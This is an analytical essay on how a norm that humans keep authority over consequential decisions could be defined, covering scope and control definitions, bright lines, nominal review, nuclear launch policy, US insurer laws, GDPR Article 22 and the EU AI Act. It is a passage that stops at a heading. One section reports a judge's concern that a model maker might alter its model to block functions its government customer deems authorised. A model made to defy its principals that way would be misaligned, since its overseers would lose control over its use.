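# Defining consequential decisions and human control so that a human-authority norm holds

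## What a human-authority norm has to define

A human-authority norm is the shared expectation that people, not AI systems, hold authority over consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a disability payment, or whether a weapon fires. Versions of it appear in data-protection law, military policy and campaign groups' statements. Few people object to the norm in general terms, but they disagree about which decisions are consequential and what a person must do to count as in control.

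The norm responds to the worry that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through a long series of ordinary delegations to AI, none of which amounts to a seizure of power. On their account, institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Once AI does that work more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people in this way, and people lose much of their leverage. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm or ministry that keeps people closely involved will tend to fall behind one that does not. The remedies they list include laws that mandate human oversight of critical decisions and cultural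 norms in favour of human agency. They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. One criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the case for the norm does not depend on the whole scenario being true, since a claimant whom a machine has wrongly refused has good reason to want an official who can correct the mistake.

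### From principle to norm

Political scientists use the word "norm" more narrowly than most people do. Jurkovich's *What Isn’t a Norm?* (2019) identifies three parts in the standard definitions from international relations: a sense of obligation, a defined actor, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. A community must share all three, and they must be specific enough for an observer to identify a violator. The expectation that governments regulate elections to keep them free and fair meets this definition. The belief that nobody should have to live on the streets is not a norm in this sense, because a whole city may hold it without thinking that anyone in particular has failed in a duty. Jurkovich calls a belief of this kind a moral principle. A shorter piece by Jurkovich, *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), summarizes the requirement as social agreement about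 "who should do what", without which there is no particular actor to shame.

By this test, "humans should stay in charge" is a principle. A current example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose section on keeping humans in charge also appears on a campaign page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. The section opens with "Humanity must remain in control," but no one could catch humanity as a whole breaking a rule. The next sentence says that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. An agency would satisfy it even if its director chose to hand every decision to a model. Most of the small delegations that worry Kulveit and colleagues would also satisfy it, because in their scenario people and institutions make them willingly. Other clauses are more definite. One requires powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let human operators shut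 them down promptly, and an inspector could at least check whether those mechanisms exist. The clause on "meaningful human control", however, calls for the authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems without specifying who holds this authority, which decisions it covers, or how much understanding is enough.

Texts like *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* have a political reason to state principles rather than norms. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Finnemore (2017) observes that principles are attractive because they permit "some fudging about behavioral obligations", whereas a norm gives duties to identifiable actors and so invites scrutiny. The declaration's signatories include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. They might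 not agree as readily on a list of decisions that no welfare office may automate. In a survey of American voters published on the declaration's website, 77% agreed that AI must stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. That is strong support for the principle, but the question did not specify which decisions people should keep.

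Passing a law does not by itself create a norm. Jurkovich notes that a law can exist without anyone believing in it. American law prohibits streaming films without paying, but nobody in Jurkovich's college dormitory shamed the students who did it. Finnemore is a little more hopeful, because many lawmakers write laws to create shared expectations, and a law often spells out who should do what. People's reaction when someone fails to comply shows whether a norm has taken hold. Jurkovich distinguishes norms from supererogatory standards, under which people are praised for doing something, such as giving to charity, but not blamed for not doing it. If customers admire a bank for having a person review every refused loan, but think no worse of a bank that has no reviewers, then human review is not yet a norm.

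### The scope definition and the control definition

Suppose someone rewrites the principle to say that a benefits agency must not refuse a claim unless an officer has read the file and had the power to grant it. The principle now has an actor, an expected action and a possible violator, along with two definitions. "Refuse a claim" is the scope definition, which sets which decisions the norm covers. "Has read the file and had the power to grant it" is the control definition, which sets what a person must know, do and be able to change to count as in control.

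A vague definition of either scope or control makes the other ineffective. If the control definition becomes "unless a person is involved", the agency can comply by having a clerk press a button beside each refusal, and even an exact scope then protects nobody. If the scope definition becomes "important decisions", the agency can classify small weekly payments as routine, or describe the machine's sorting of claims as preparation for a decision. The officer's strict duty to read the file then applies to very few decisions.

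The definitions can also affect each other. Some norms apply only when the AI makes a decision alone. This condition is an influence threshold, a test of how much the AI must contribute before the norm applies. Under such a threshold, the clerk's button press satisfies a weak definition of control and also takes the decision out of the norm's scope, so no requirement about the quality of human control applies.

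### Two officers and 12,000 claims

These definitions can be hard to apply, as an invented case shows. A benefits agency receives 12,000 claims a month. An AI system ranks the claims and drafts a decision on each. Two officers, who have 280 working hours a month between them, must sign every decision before the letter goes out.

The officers have an average of 84 seconds for each claim if they spend no time on meetings, phone calls or talking to claimants. If they spent ten minutes on each file they read, they could read 1,680 files a month, or 14% of the total, and would have to sign the other 10,320 unread.

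The facts so far do not settle whether a human decides here. The officers hold the legal authority, they can decline to sign, and a court would know whom to summon. Perhaps most of the claims are so simple that 84 seconds is enough. But the officers see each claim only after the AI has ranked it and drafted an answer, and an officer who corrects a draft has less time for other claims. It would help to know how often the officers change a draft, whether the drafts they change are the ones that were wrong, what happens to the claims at the bottom of the ranking, and who decided that two officers were enough.

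The case does not depend on bad motives. Kulveit and colleagues expect lower costs and greater consistency to draw states towards automated administration, and a series of sensible budgets could reduce an office from forty officers to two.

### Rules, standards and precision

Anyone drafting a norm for this agency must choose how much to settle in advance, which lawyers describe as a choice between rules and standards. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" as an example of a rule and "do not drive recklessly" as an example of a standard. With a rule, the community decides beforehand which conduct is unacceptable, usually through a legislature, whereas with a standard it decides afterwards on the facts of the case, usually through a court. For the agency, "an officer must spend ten minutes on each refusal" would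 be a rule, and "an officer must give each refusal adequate consideration" would be a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of choosing between the two. Rules typically cost more to create. Standards tend to cost more later, both for people deciding how to act and for adjudicators judging what they did. With 12,000 claims a month, the cost of working out what "adequate" means would mount up quickly. Kaplow also separates when a command's content is set from how detailed it is, a useful distinction here because people often confuse the two. A rule may be very simple, or it may run to forty pages of categories and exceptions. A bright line, as the term applies to human authority, is a simple rule whose breach an observer can recognise from one or two plain facts, without weighing circumstances.

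Precision is the degree to which a text narrows reasonable disagreement about what it requires. Its importance depends on who interprets the text. Courts are weak or absent in most of international politics, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors subject to an imprecise norm mostly interpret it themselves. Vague language works better when a strong institution backs it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts and agencies have developed increasingly precise precedent about what that covers. A benefits agency that judges for itself whether its officers gave "adequate consideration" is more like a state interpreting its own treaty than a company whose conduct is judged by an antitrust court.

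But a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal. "Drive slowly" would restrain these drivers more than a limit of 55. Similarly, a ten-minute minimum could lead officers who used to take twenty minutes to conclude that ten is enough. Drafters can also use precise language to create exceptions and loopholes.

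### Robustness and evasion

A norm also has to be robust. Robustness is how well a norm keeps its support and its effect on conduct when people dispute or break it. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise an influential account by the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who divide robustness into validity (whether people accept the norm in what they say) and facticity (whether it guides what they do). The account uses four indicators: acceptance in treaties or public discourse, third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions.

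These indicators need not move together. Large majorities of voters could go on endorsing human control while the two officers signed whatever the machine produced. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that assessments of robustness vary widely and often reach competing conclusions, and this divergence between indicators may help explain why. There is some evidence that precise norms last longer, but anyone who makes that claim should specify whether they last in speech or in conduct.

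Compliance is an especially unreliable indicator because some of it is evasion. Búzás (2017), in *Evading international law*, defines evasion as intentionally complying with the letter of a law while violating its purpose, in order to reduce an inconvenient obligation and remain arguably legal. Búzás calls it a "false positive" because it looks like compliance but can have the effect of a violation. In 2001, Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport to turn passengers back before they flew, because it wanted fewer asylum seekers from the Czech Republic, many of whom were Roma. The Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside the country of their nationality. The passengers had not left the Czech Republic, so British courts found no breach of the Convention.

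Open violation is easier to detect than evasion. If the agency's rule requires a signature and the system sends out unsigned refusals, an auditor can count them. If officers sign in batches of two hundred without reading, the auditor still finds 12,000 signatures. Nominal review is human sign-off that meets the form of a control definition but does not affect outcomes. It is evasion when managers set up the work to produce that result. But Búzás's definition of evasion requires intent, and two conscientious officers with 84 seconds a claim may reach the same result without anyone intending it. A control definition that covers only deliberate evasion will therefore miss much nominal review.

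According to Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, lawmakers translate social norms into law imperfectly, and practices contrary to a norm persist in the gaps even where states technically comply with the law. Drafters of a human-authority norm face this difficulty in defining both which decisions the norm covers and what counts as human control.

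### Four positions

Some people would set a few bright-line rules for the gravest decisions, so that anyone can see when an AI system has broken one. Others would list the domains the norm covers, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and add an effect threshold to pick out the decisions that seriously affect someone's life. A third approach concentrates on defining control, with process standards for the time, information, competence and power to change the result that a human reviewer must have. Some drafters deliberately use open wording, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and leave the people and institutions who apply it to decide what it means as cases arise.

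## The case for a few bright lines

People who favour bright lines would forbid a handful of delegations outright and leave everything else alone. For instance, they might rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon or refuse a patient treatment. Such a list misses most decisions, including nearly all of those a benefits agency makes, but they accept this because they think a ban that everybody can recognise will restrain conduct better than a broad duty whose breach is always arguable. Their reasoning draws on the study of war and of constitutions. In both fields, there is often no court above the parties, and a limit lasts only while people keep treating a breach as a breach.

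### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked how enemies who can barely communicate keep a war limited. The European powers did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have settled on many other rules, such as gas against soldiers only, gas for the defending side only, or gas only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer or more sensible. But "no gas" was almost the only rule that each side could expect the other to choose too. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances, and each side could only guess the other's answers. A failed first attempt at a limit might also have ended the chance of having any.

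Schelling concludes that a tacit limit has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In Korea the line ran between atomic weapons and all others, and a cap on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to stabilise. A country can show that it is staying out of a ground war by sending no troops, but once it sends some, it cannot easily convince anyone that no more will follow. By the same logic, a ministry can defend a promise to automate no refusals more easily than a promise to automate at most 30% of them, because it would have trouble explaining why 35% would be wrong.

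Schelling acknowledges that the parties may have to accept a rule that treats one of them unfairly, or needlessly inconveniences both, because it is the only one they can coordinate on. A ban on refusals by machine will therefore forbid some refusals that the machine would have got right. Bright lines are also hard to replace. Schelling suggests that parties may respect a rule partly because, once it is broken, they cannot be sure of finding another in time.

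Each side held back from using gas because the other could reply in kind, a threat that is absent from most AI delegation. In a passage of his later book *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argues that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, does not itself explain the restraint. Nobody can reply in kind to a ministry that automates its refusals, so something else has to deter a breach of the norm.

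### Citizens who must agree on what a breach is

One candidate is the disapproval of onlookers. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A later version, in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005), starts from a sovereign and two citizens who can stop the sovereign only by acting together. Resistance is costly and fails if only one citizen resists, so each resists only if she expects the other to. Suppose the sovereign seizes a farm, and one citizen calls it theft while the other calls it a lawful tax. Neither can count on the other, and a sovereign who knows this has no reason to stop. The sovereign can also harm one citizen and leave the other alone, or share the proceeds with her, which gives her a reason not to help. A limit on power enforces itself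 when the sovereign complies because it expects both citizens to resist a violation.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, analyze a commercial case with two buyers and a seller. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller from cheating, but each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating. The buyers therefore need a public classification of conduct that gives one clear answer, and each must know that the other uses it. Each has to predict how the other will read the rule and what the other expects of her. Hadfield and Weingast infer that such an arrangement can tolerate much less ambiguity than a person deciding alone could.

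Whether a breach is sanctioned can depend heavily on how reliably observers recognise it. Suppose ten observers, perhaps journalists, unions, regulators and rival firms, can sanction a breach if at least seven of them object. Each recognises a breach with probability *p* and objects whenever they recognise one. If their judgements are independent, the chance that the sanction succeeds is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 10, of C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* observers from ten. The sanction succeeds about 99.9% of the time at *p* = 0.95, which might describe a bright line, but only about 38% of the time at *p* = 0.6, which might describe a vague standard and means that six observers object on average.

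Independence is a strong assumption, since observers read the same newspapers and listen to the same lawyers. If all ten always judged alike, the sanction would succeed as often as a single observer recognised the breach, which is 95% of the time for the bright line and 60% for the vague standard. The bright line would still do better, but by much less than if the observers judged independently.

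Now suppose that objecting is risky, as it is in Weingast's model, and that an observer objects only if the sanction is then more likely than not to succeed. She needs at least six of the other nine to object too. With independent judgements and *p* = 0.95, the chance that at least six of them recognise the breach is about 99.9%, so she objects if she expects the others to act on what they see. At *p* = 0.6 the chance is about 48%, so she stays silent. The others reason the same way, so the sanction never succeeds.

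| Assumption about the observers | Success at *p* = 0.95 | Success at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge independently, always object to a breach they recognise | 99.9% | 38% |
| All judge alike, always object to a breach they recognise | 95% | 60% |
| Judge independently, object only if success is more likely than not | 99.9%, or 0 if each expects silence | 0 |

Even a perfectly clear rule can fail under the last assumption, because ten people who each expect the other nine to keep quiet will all keep quiet. A clear rule makes it possible for people to object together, but they also need some reason to expect that others will object.

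The model has some historical support. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) argues that the charter of 1215 collapsed within about three months partly because of vague clauses. King John had promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests and to return property taken "unjustly", but the text defined neither term. The reissues that ended with the charter of 1225 dropped the property clauses, dealt with the forests in a separate document, and lasted. But they also removed a court of 25 barons whose power to seize the king's property had given John a strong reason to break the deal, so vagueness can't fully explain the collapse. An earlier study, *Law, Focal Points, and Fiscal Discipline*, makes a similar argument about balanced-budget rules and assesses it with data on American states. It argues that such rules work because bond investors know when to punish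 a government, so their effectiveness depends more on clarity than on courts.

### Human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a well-chosen limit of Schelling's type, because a launch by machine differs in kind from a launch by a person, and neither government had to give up anything it was known to want. However, it was a political statement that included no definitions or provision for inspection.

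American law has a slightly different scope. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed the following month, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions.

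The differences would matter if an AI system combined satellite and radar data, reported that forty missiles were on their way and recommended a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide followed the recommendation. Officers would then carry out the order. A human would have made the decision that the Lima statement reserves for humans, and humans would have taken the actions that the statute protects. Only the 2022 wording, which extends to the information behind the decision, would clearly require a person somewhere in the warning system as well. The line is clear at the moment of launch but less clear in the steps leading up to it.

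Someone who wants only a few bright lines can accept this, since the worst outcome is a machine that launches by itself and all three texts reject that. A more serious difficulty is that neither Washington nor Beijing can see inside the other's command system. Gas on a battlefield was easy to detect, but the two governments could agree on what counts as handing over the launch decision and still not know that the other had done it. The ten observers would then have no chance to object.

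### Who may refuse medical care

Health insurers in the United States often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, has to decide whether the care is necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

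California law already barred people without the right clinical licence from refusing care on these grounds, so an insurer could not give the job to a clerk. SB 1120 applied the same restriction to software. This probably made the rule easier to explain and defend, because patients, doctors and regulators already knew that a refusal should come from a clinician. The main prohibition also covers only decisions that deny or delay care, which patients are likely to contest.

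Other states followed with superficially similar wording. Maryland adopted much the same ban on software that denies, delays or modifies care. Texas's SB 815 forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Nebraska's LB 77 forbids only the use of an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

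Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing care and drafts the letter, and a physician agrees and signs it. In Nebraska, the insurer can argue that the physician's agreement was a basis for the decision alongside the algorithm's recommendation. In Texas, a patient can argue that the algorithm partly made the decision. In Arizona, the outcome depends on whether the physician exercised independent judgement, which a signature cannot prove. All these laws draw on the idea that doctors, not algorithms, should decide to refuse care, but they set different limits on an algorithm's influence, and the stricter limits depend on facts that a patient cannot see.

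This group of laws still contains a bright line. In California, a refusal that no clinician has signed is a breach, and the patient needs only the insurer's records to prove it. California also requires the clinician to consider the patient's circumstances. That requirement is a standard for the quality of review, and it raises the same problem as the benefits officers who had 84 seconds for each claim.

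### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful use"

The most public test of bright lines so far began as a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later court opinion's account of what followed. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.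 President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

The Pentagon's case is mainly about who has the authority to set limits. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Emil Michael, the department's lead AI negotiator, said it always complies with the law and the Constitution and has strict policies on human oversight of weapons. On this view, Congress, the courts and an elected president already set the limits, and a supplier that adds its own is claiming a share of military command that no voter gave it. Hegseth said more crudely that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The department also had a practical reason for concern, as Judge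 Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington later wrote that it reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop the model performing functions the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

This is a good argument about who should draw the line. A norm meant to keep accountable people in charge is hard to reconcile with a veto for a company's chief executive. But the argument leaves open whether existing law draws the line at all, and Anthropic complained that it does not. Amodei gave the example of commercial data. The government may lawfully buy Americans' location histories, browsing records and financial details from brokers, and AI could turn those purchases into something close to mass surveillance. "It was just never useful before the era of AI," Amodei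 told CBS, in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting such public information in bulk, and the Pentagon refused. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) objects that questions of this size are being settled in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures and international forums. Congress could meet the Pentagon's objection by writing the same lines into a statute.

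OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said it still had three red lines. According to The Decoder, these prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to run autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions. The weapons clause, as the company first published it, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same kinds of rules.

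Each prohibition therefore applies only where some other rule already requires a human. For weapons, the relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as The Decoder points out, does not require a person to approve each strike. If the department decided that a commander had exercised appropriate judgement by releasing a swarm of drones in the morning, it could argue that the clause does not stop an OpenAI model from choosing the targets in the afternoon. The department also writes the directive, and critics told Axios that the Pentagon could change the weapons provision at will. Anthropic refused the terms it was offered for a similar reason. They included some of its own language, but the company thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it judged this necessary, according to a person familiar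 with the talks, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

OpenAI defended the wording as only one safeguard among several. It said its models would run only on cloud servers, not on the weapons themselves, that it would keep control of its own safety systems, and that employees with security clearances would work alongside government staff. It also said the deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. The cloud restriction does help, since an operator can cut the connection. But it does not put a person in charge of each strike, because a drone could receive its targeting decisions from a server.

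Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, replied that critics cannot distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and also believe that Anthropic's contractual bans would have held. She is right that a contract does not enforce itself against a determined government, but an explicit exclusion makes a breach easier for others to recognise. An employee or a judge who learned that Claude had picked targets alone could call it a breach at once. With OpenAI's clause, they would first have to establish what department policy required at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he worried about a future dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal, and by 4 March he was trying to amend the deal.

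The episode closely resembles Weingast's model. A refusal by one supplier did not move the Pentagon, which could punish that supplier and sign with another. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* reports that employees at OpenAI and Google had urged their companies to stand with Anthropic, and The Decoder argues that a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon far less room to maneuver. OpenAI and Anthropic could both say they were defending the same red lines, because they gave the lines the same names even though they used different tests for what crossed them. Customers did react, but they penalized OpenAI rather than the Pentagon. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and OpenAI published details of its contract under the pressure. The Pentagon would reject the comparison with Weingast's model, since it never accepted that Anthropic's terms were a limit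 it could breach.

The dispute is still in the courts, because the government used two legal designations and Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful because the Pentagon had used it to punish the company for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security, so the Pentagon may go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, because the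 full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeal concerns what a government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so a win for Anthropic would not decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. While the September ruling stands, a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose its contract and also have its products barred from other defence work.

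### Narrow coverage and words that need defining

The obvious objection to bright lines is that they cover so little. The agency with 12,000 claims a month could automate every one without crossing a line on nuclear weapons, medical refusals or drones. Bright lines would barely address Kulveit and colleagues' worry about ordinary delegations. Supporters can reply that public attention is scarce, and that a line which holds can later be extended to a similar case, as California extended a rule about clerks to software. That is a fair reply, but extension takes time, and meanwhile people may take a short list to mean that everything outside it is permitted.

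A bright line can also be based on reasons that will not last. Amodei has said that Anthropic does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, but that today's models are too unreliable for them. Reliability is a matter of degree, so as models improve, the company will face pressure to replace "none" with "some, after testing", the kind of limit that Schelling thought was so hard to hold.

The terms themselves are also open to dispute. Suppose an officer approves two hundred targets at six in the morning, and the drones then choose the order and timing of the attacks, replace any target that has moved, and return if the officer recalls them. Reasonable people will disagree about whether these weapons are "fully autonomous". "Mass surveillance" is even vaguer, because "mass" is a matter of quantity. Anthropic's request for a specific ban on bulk collection of public data suggests that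 the company knew the phrase would not be enough.

Drafters can solve much of this problem by replacing the adjective with a specific required act, such as a named person approving each target or a licensed clinician signing each refusal. Observers can recognise a breach of such a rule almost every time, as the calculation with ten observers requires. But the simpler the required act, the easier it is to perform without thinking. An officer can approve two hundred targets in two minutes. This may be tolerable for a nuclear launch, because launches are rare and the person responsible is unlikely to act absent-mindedly. But if a clinician has several hundred refusals to sign in a morning, a bright line guarantees little more than that each one is signed.

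## The case for lists of domains and effects

The decisions most people will face are more like a refused benefit claim than a missile launch. Legislators who want the norm to cover such decisions usually list the fields where it applies, set a threshold for how seriously a decision must affect someone, and attach duties or rights to every decision that qualifies. The European Union and Colorado have both written lengthy laws of this kind and have been revising them.

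### What a list offers

A list lets an organisation find out whether the law covers a piece of software before buying it. An employer who sees "employment" in a statute knows that a tool for screening applicants needs attention, and a florist can see that software for ordering tulips is not covered. If the law applied only to "important" decisions, both might need a lawyer. By Kaplow's reasoning, it is cheaper for a legislature to settle the question once than for thousands of employers to work it out separately.

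Lists also cover harm that accumulates in small amounts. If the benefits agency's system wrongly refused 2% of its 12,000 monthly claims, 240 people a month would lose money the state owed them, but newspapers would not report this as a machine taking control.

Schelling's and Weingast's arguments for very simple limits have less force here, because they concern parties with no dependable court above them. A bank in France is subject to a data-protection authority and courts that can apply a complicated rule, publish their reading of it and punish a bank that gets it wrong, so onlookers do not all have to recognise a breach immediately.

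A list is also fairly easy to correct. Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add new uses to the Act's list if they fall within one of its existing areas and pose a comparable risk. Colorado's legislators rewrote most of their law in 2026 but kept seven of its eight domains. They mostly changed how much an AI must contribute to a decision and what an organisation then owes the person affected.

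### Three conditions at once

A law of this kind usually applies to a decision only if it falls in a listed domain, affects someone seriously enough, and the AI contributed enough to it. An organisation that can show that any one of these conditions is not met has no obligations under the law for that decision.

The condition that is hardest to prove therefore largely determines how much the law covers. Suppose a regulator has a 98% chance of proving the domain, an 85% chance of proving the effect and a 60% chance of proving the AI's influence. If the chances are independent, the regulator proves all three about half the time (0.98 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50). A perfect domain list would raise that only to 51%, whereas a 90% chance of proving influence would raise it to 75%. The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic, because a company can hardly deny that it was hiring, while outsiders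 rarely know how its staff used the AI's output.

### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, is the oldest of the laws compared here. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's explanatory recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

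Article 22 has no list of domains. A decision in any field qualifies if its effect is serious enough, so the drafters could not leave a field out by mistake. But an organisation gets less warning that a decision is covered, since it has to judge for itself whether the effect is "similarly significant".

A fully automated decision with serious effects is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

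The weak point in Article 22 is the word "solely", because the article does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. European regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. These readings narrow the gap, but an organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 still has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

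In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current provision as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to the Commission's proposal to move away from it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also criticised this move. The change in wording could matter because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, even if the new rule permits automation in the same three cases. The Commission also wanted to let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision, which would have widened the contract exception considerably.

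The member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22, which appear to have been dropped from an early compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Governments settled their common position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that they now have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The amendments to the GDPR were still a proposal when Turki wrote about them on 17 November in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), so Article 22 continues to apply in its original form.

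### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists particular uses of AI under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The uses under essential services, for instance, include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, and systems that score creditworthiness unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. A use that fits a heading but none of its entries is not on the list. Systems on the list count as "high-risk", so their makers and users have duties, including human oversight.

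Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This provision combines a threshold for effect with one for influence. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 53*, a system does not materially influence an outcome if it has no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

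Article 6(3) gives four ways to qualify. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type. It may improve work a human has finished, such as by polishing a letter's language. It may detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's marks that depart from her usual practice, as long as it does not replace or sway her assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating a file.

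"Preparatory" is the easiest of these to stretch. An agency might argue that putting 12,000 claims in order is only preparation, even if officers have almost no time left when they reach the claims at the bottom. The drafters closed much of this gap by treating any listed system that profiles people as always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, economic situation or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants or claimants nearly always does this, so the exemptions mostly help tools that handle documents. The profiling rule is good because an inspector can apply it by looking at the software's task, without measuring how much the software influenced anyone.

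The maker of a system first judges whether it is exempt, and must document its reasons. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines make clear that human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. A company can still cite the human's role as evidence that its system only prepares a decision, but it can't avoid the rules merely by adding a reviewer, as it might hope to under Article 22.

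Organisations do not yet have to meet the duties for Annex III systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, and describes a grace period for certain existing systems. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so organisations will have had more than three years to read the Annex III list before its duties apply.

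### Colorado's two lists

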